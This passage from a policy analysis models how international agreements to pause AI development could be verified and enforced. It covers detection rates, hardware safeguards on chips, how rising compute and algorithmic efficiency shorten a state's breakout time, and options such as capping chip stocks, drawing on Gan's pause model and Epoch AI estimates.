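Laboratory work can count towards deterrence if others have some chance of discovering it. When the chance of a finding differs between stages, the monthly rate in each stage is multiplied by the stage's length in months, and the products must add up to at least ξ. Only time in which a finding would still allow a response counts. If intelligence agencies have a rate of only 0.01 findings a month against a secret laboratory, or roughly a 1 per cent chance each month, two years of laboratory work contributes 0.24 of the 0.383 that Gan's payoffs require. A slow stage can therefore add more to deterrence than a fast one, even if surveillance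 of it is worse.

This works only if a finding about the laboratory leads to a response. Governments have legitimate reasons to test the security of their own chips, so an agreement would have to specify what research it allows and who may observe it. A state that finished the work before signing would also face no further risk of discovery at this stage.

### Stronger hardware or faster detection

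Since deterrence depends on m × w, doubling the window deters as much as doubling the rate of findings, and a planner should buy whichever is cheaper. If each had a constant unit price and the whole window had to be bought, the cheapest plan would be to split spending equally between them. In practice, the training run provides part of the window for free, and the response delay uses up some of it.

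The table applies Gan's value of ξ to the 100,000 chips of the worked example. In the first row, the state converts 2,000 chips a day, others need 30 days to respond, and the laboratory work is secret. Each later row changes one assumption.

| Case | Findings a month needed, run of 10^26 FLOP | Run of 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.49 | 0.041 |
| Secret laboratory work takes four years instead of two | 0.49 | 0.041 |
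| Others respond in 7 days | 0.25 | 0.038 |
| Two years of laboratory work, with 0.01 findings a month | 0.18 | 0.015 |
| The state converts only 200 chips a day | 0.08 | 0.023 |
| The state finds a fleet-wide defeat | No rate is enough | 0.044 |

These figures use payoffs that Gan chose for a different situation. A run of 10^26 FLOP would probably bring a smaller advantage than the breakout in the model, so it would be less tempting. The comparison between rows is more informative than any single number.

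For the shorter run, slowing conversion is the most effective change in the table. It reduces the monitoring needed by about five-sixths, which could justify heavy spending on enclosures, but one fleet-wide flaw would make all of that spending useless. Hardware spending should therefore go first to preventing such flaws, and only then to making each chip harder to open. For the longer run, tougher enclosures matter less because the months of training already give others a fairly long response window.

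Money spent on responding faster has a similar effect to money spent on slowing conversion. Cutting the response delay from 30 days to 7 adds 23 days to the window for every kind of breakout that others can see. A faster response may also be cheap, if it mostly means agreeing on procedures and preparing in advance.

Detection also covers routes that avoid the safeguard. A stronger enclosure protects only the chips inside it, while an informant or a power meter may reveal a prohibited run on any chips. The IAEA advises designers of nuclear facility protection to balance detection, delay and response, and to make every route about equally difficult for an intruder. By that standard, if a state has a large stock of unguarded chips, there is reason to spend on finding and watching them before improving the safeguards on the rest.

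Some hardware, such as a tamper-evident seal, may add little delay but raises the chance that an inspector will notice the conversion. Such a safeguard could therefore deter conversion better than one that is harder to break but shows no sign of tampering.

More detection is not always better, though. If inspectors accepted weaker evidence to act sooner, they would also raise more false alarms, and each could set off the race that the agreement was meant to prevent. Gan leaves out this risk by assuming that every finding is true. One false alarm every ten years would give a 36-month pause a 26 per cent chance of collapsing because of a false alarm, reducing the value of cooperation from 2.5 to about 2.1. Gan's cost of monitoring also covers only resources, and leaves out the military secrets that inspectors might learn.

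Faster detection can make a pause harder to begin. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that are already racing and must decide whether to stop for good. Each learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay, much like the one in Gan's model. If the delay is very long, both may race forever, because neither expects the other to stop soon in response to its own stop. But if the firms only partly trust each other, shortening the delay can at first make stopping harder, because each would rather wait for confirmation that the other has stopped. Shortening it further removes this problem. The same temptation to wait could delay the start of an agreement between states, unless both commit to stopping on the same date.

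## How growing compute and better algorithms shorten breakout time

An agreement can run out of response time without anyone violating it. Suppose that when it starts, a state would need a year to complete a dangerous training run. As the state buys more chips for permitted uses, it gains computing power that it could later turn to the run. Meanwhile, better algorithms reduce the FLOP needed for a model of a given ability. The two effects multiply:

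Length of run after t years = length at the start ÷ (yearly growth in computing power × yearly gain in efficiency)^t

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given AI capability, but enrichment has no equivalent. Iran could install better centrifuges, but a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium would still take about 5,000 separative work units (SWU).

The table assumes that each year computing power grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Both rates are within the range of recent estimates.

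| What grows | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power only | 365 days | 146 days | 58 days |
| Efficiency only | 365 days | 122 days | 41 days |
| Both | 365 days | 49 days | 6 days |

Growth in computing power and better algorithms both shorten the time a state needs to build a dangerous model, which a limit set in FLOP is meant to prevent. Only the growth in computing power shortens the time the state needs to reach that limit.

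### How fast each is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. It also estimates that the total stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and a November 2026 entry in its *Data Insights* gives the latest yearly growth in capacity as 2.6-fold. These figures are for the whole world, and one state's stock may grow faster or slower.

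Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more. Scher and Thiergart use a rate of about threefold a year, which means a model needing 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about threefold, based on the falling price of reaching a given benchmark score with openly available models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. This supports their rate only loosely, because it measures the cost of using models, not training them. A review by Epoch AI found that the compute needed for the first and largest stage of training falls several-fold a year, but its author advised against trusting the specific numbers.

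The rate may be far higher for a state that is catching up. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares the training compute of models that reached the same benchmark scores at different dates. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median score level and 60-fold on a weighted average. The author expects a fall of about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to 200-fold. These figures are higher than estimates for the first stage of training partly because those estimates leave out the gains from training a new model on a stronger one's outputs. A state could benefit from this only if it were trying to match a rival's existing model rather than build the first model of its kind.

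An agreement might slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many efficiency gains depend strongly on the scale of training. These gains may have looked like steady progress partly because the training compute of notable models was growing about fourfold a year. If a FLOP limit stopped that growth, the efficiency of permitted runs might improve more slowly. A state that broke the limit with a much larger run would still get the gains that come with scale.

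Growth in a state's chip stock shortens breakout time less if the state has to defeat the safeguard chip by chip. In the worked example, two years of 2.5-fold annual growth would multiply the state's computing power by 6.25. If the state could defeat the safeguard on all its chips at once, this growth would cut the time for the 10^27 FLOP run from 292 days to 47. If it had to convert its chips at 2,000 a day, and all the growth came from more chips of the same type, the time would fall only from 317 days to 171. The 10^26 FLOP run would still take 54 days, because it would finish before technicians reached most of the new chips. This benefit is smaller if the state replaces its old chips with faster ones, because each conversion then frees more computing power. With 100,000 chips that are each 6.25 times as fast, the 10^27 FLOP run would take 72 days.

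### Gan's shrinking window

Gan's model of a pause shows how this growth could end an agreement between two countries even if both comply. The agreement lasts only while the follower would need at least 6.89 months to catch up secretly. If it could catch up faster, deterring it would take more monitoring than the countries would pay for. Neither country improves its AI during the pause, so the gap between them stays the same. But their compute doubles every six months, so the later the follower starts cheating, the faster it could catch up.

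| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Findings a month needed to deter it | Value of the agreement, less monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0 to each country, so the agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9. Catch-up time falls more slowly than compute grows, partly because Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research, and partly because most of the follower's early progress comes from the leader's ideas, which do not spread faster when the follower buys chips.

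A fixed deadline for detecting a breakout fails along this path. Suppose catching up takes a year at the start, and the parties agree that monitors must detect a breakout within a year. If the follower begins cheating at month 12 and monitors detect it ten months later, they have met the deadline, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before detection.

The date of 18.9 months depends heavily on how fast compute grows. Gan assumes that it doubles every six months, or quadruples every year, which is faster than any of Epoch AI's recent estimates. Refitting Gan's equations to a nine-month doubling time gives about month 27, a figure that is not in the paper. If compute doubled every three months, the agreement would last only until month 10.9. It would also fail at month 10.9 if compute grew at the original rate but the leader needed two months to restart its programme.

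Gan counts a breakout as successful once the follower passes the paused leader, though this definition is questionable. In the model, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule at month 36 and still reaches the most advanced level of AI first, in month 39.6. The shrinking window therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a government could use it for military advantage. On the other hand, the model has no separate term for better algorithms, and the window would probably shrink faster if research on them continued in secret or outside the two countries.

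### Rivals with similar resources

In Gan's main case, the follower does its own research only as fast as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would allow. A follower that relies on its own research instead of the leader's ideas speeds up as its compute grows and doesn't slow down as the gap closes.

At the start of the pause, a follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. It would need only 2.4 months after one year and 1.2 months after two. Halving the cost of monitoring would let the agreement begin, but Gan's formula implies the agreement would last only about five months.

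When countries have equal capability, any secret progress immediately puts the cheater ahead. The window then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If the cheater needs a lead equal to the first 12 months of progress at full speed, the agreement lasts until month 12.4. If it needs only six months' progress, no agreement is possible at the baseline cost.

The United States and China fall between these cases. About 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. China therefore has about a seventh of the American total, far from equality but well above 1.7 per cent. If a follower with a seventh of the leader's compute is six months behind and learns nothing from the leader, Gan's formula gives a catch-up time of about ten months and an agreement that lasts about eight. Learning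 from the leader would shorten both. The calculation is a rough guide at best because it treats each country's chips as one research programme, but it suggests that Gan's main case is too optimistic about these two countries.

### What three months of delay could add

Gan's model contains no hardware safeguards. The following example, which is not Gan's, adds one to the main case.

Suppose the follower's chips carry a safeguard that blocks capability research, and defeating it takes three months of work that others could detect. The follower starts that work at month 24. Without the safeguard, it would catch up in 5.74 months, too little time for the leader. With it, the secret programme cannot begin until month 27. The follower's compute has grown in the meantime, so catching up then takes only about 5.1 months, estimated from the nearest values in Gan's tables. The leader's window is:

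3 months + 5.1 months = 8.1 months

This is above the critical 6.89, so the agreement still holds. The window would stay long enough until about month 29, after which the pause is due to end before a breakout could succeed. Three months of visible delay would extend the agreement by about ten months, because late in the pause the catch-up time falls by only about a week each month.

The benefit disappears if the follower secretly prepares to defeat the safeguards. If it did the three months of work in secret from month 24, others would have nothing to detect until month 27, and the window would be 5.1 months, which is too short. If it had finished the work before month 24, the window would be 5.74 months, which is also too short.

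The example also assumes that monitors are as likely to notice the work to break the safeguard as the research that follows, and that the leader can restart immediately. If the leader's own chips carried the same safeguard and getting them released took more than about five weeks, the window would again be too short.

### Smaller runs are easier to hide

Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a hidden project needs. Koopmanschap and Barten examined which parts of enforcement would stop working first as the compute needed for a violation falls. They expect the search for hidden data centres to fail first, because inspectors would have many more buildings to check and less to distinguish them by. They expect monitoring of declared chips to keep working, since inspectors check each chip individually, although it would cost more as more actors become able to break the rules.

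The next table shows how soon this could happen if a dangerous run needs 100,000 H100s at the start of an agreement and the time allowed for the run stays the same.

| Chips needed | How easy a site is to find | At threefold progress a year | At 20-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | Mostly detectable if nobody conceals it | After 2.1 years | After 9 months |
| 1,000 H100s | Hard to distinguish from other commercial buildings | After 4.2 years | After 18 months |
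| 100 H100s | Uses as much power as millions of ordinary businesses | After 6.3 years | After 28 months |

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip enters a monitored facility, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. That is true if the limit stays fixed. But if inspectors overlooked 5,000 chips because that was too few to matter, better algorithms could make those chips sufficient within three years, even at the slower rate, and the chips would probably still be working.

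The eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare focus more on preventing the misuse of declared chips than on finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten stop short of concluding that research should concentrate on detection, because progress there may be harder.

Efficiency can also improve suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. Governments could prepare for a steady threefold decline, but a jump of that size might come with little warning.

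### Keeping the window open

Gan suggests a response standard that tightens over time. In the main case, the leader would have to be able to detect and answer a breakout within 12 months at the start, 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. The parties could write such a schedule into the agreement, though it would be better to tie it to the measured stock of compute than to the calendar, since growth in new capacity fell from sixfold to 2.5-fold within about a year. But to meet the schedule, inspectors would need twice as many findings a month by month 24 as at the start, and the countries in Gan's model would refuse to pay for that.

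Cheaper monitoring addresses that problem directly, and the countries could also commit to equal amounts of safety research and verify it, though neither measure stops the window from shrinking. At half the monitoring cost, Gan's agreement lasts until month 31.8, when the scheduled restart would come before a breakout could succeed. Gan estimates that the research commitment would make the agreement valuable enough to last until month 25.5, but this estimate applies a simulated reduction in risk to an assumed starting figure.

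A cap on chip stocks would stop the part of the decline in breakout time that comes from hardware. If both countries froze their computing power when the pause began, Gan's equations give a constant catch-up time of about 15 months. The Iran deal capped centrifuges in the same way. The cap would have to be measured in computing power, because a state could otherwise replace old chips with faster ones. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include caps on chip production.

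The AI Futures Project's Plan A instead lets computing capacity grow. The group wants AI to keep improving to some extent, partly so that it can help with safety research. It thinks getting that improvement from chips is safer than getting it from algorithms, because inspectors can count and guard chips, while algorithms leak to covert projects. The extra computing power would go to safer methods, such as models that reason in readable text instead of in numbers that people cannot interpret.

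A member of the group calls the extra chips "dry tinder" and concedes that, if the agreement collapsed, they could easily leave the world at greater risk than if there had been no slowdown. To reduce this risk, the plan is to build the new data centres where their owners would have to destroy them. More chips also make verification harder. A hidden stock of 100,000 H100s is 0.5 per cent of 20 million chips but only 0.05 per cent of 200 million, so inspectors would have to account for the larger total ten times as precisely.

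The group's comparison of chips and algorithms is convincing, but it supports building more chips only if a defector could not keep using them. Governments would need to be confident that they could destroy the chips, or that the safeguards could not fail across the whole fleet. Until then, capping the number of chips is the safer way to preserve response time.

Since a cap on chips doesn't stop algorithms from improving, the parties might also lower the FLOP limit as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues would allow their limits to change after the agreement takes effect. If efficiency tripled each year, their limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 10^23 after two years to exclude the same models. But the 16 H100s that anyone may own without monitoring, which would take two years to reach the old limit, could reach the new one in under three months. Restoring the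 two years would mean monitoring anyone who owned more than one H100. If the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to train the excluded models, and Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could or should monitor those computers.

They therefore propose restricting the research itself. Monitored training runs could use only approved techniques, and governments would use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to look for prohibited work. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research. They describe such restrictions as controversial and normally a bad idea, but necessary here. Verification would be difficult, because a new algorithm can fit in a notebook and a researcher can work on one without a large data centre. Even a partly effective restriction would still slow the decline,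 which chip caps do not affect.

By scheduling an end to the pause, the parties avoid promising protection they cannot sustain. An 18-month pause would end just before Gan's main case becomes unworkable, whereas the pause in Plan A is meant to last five years. The parties could renew a short pause if they had found cheaper monitoring or agreed on a cap, but renewal alone would not restore the lost breakout time, because the chips added during the pause would still exist. If they let the pause expire, both would resume development with far more computing power than they had when they stopped.
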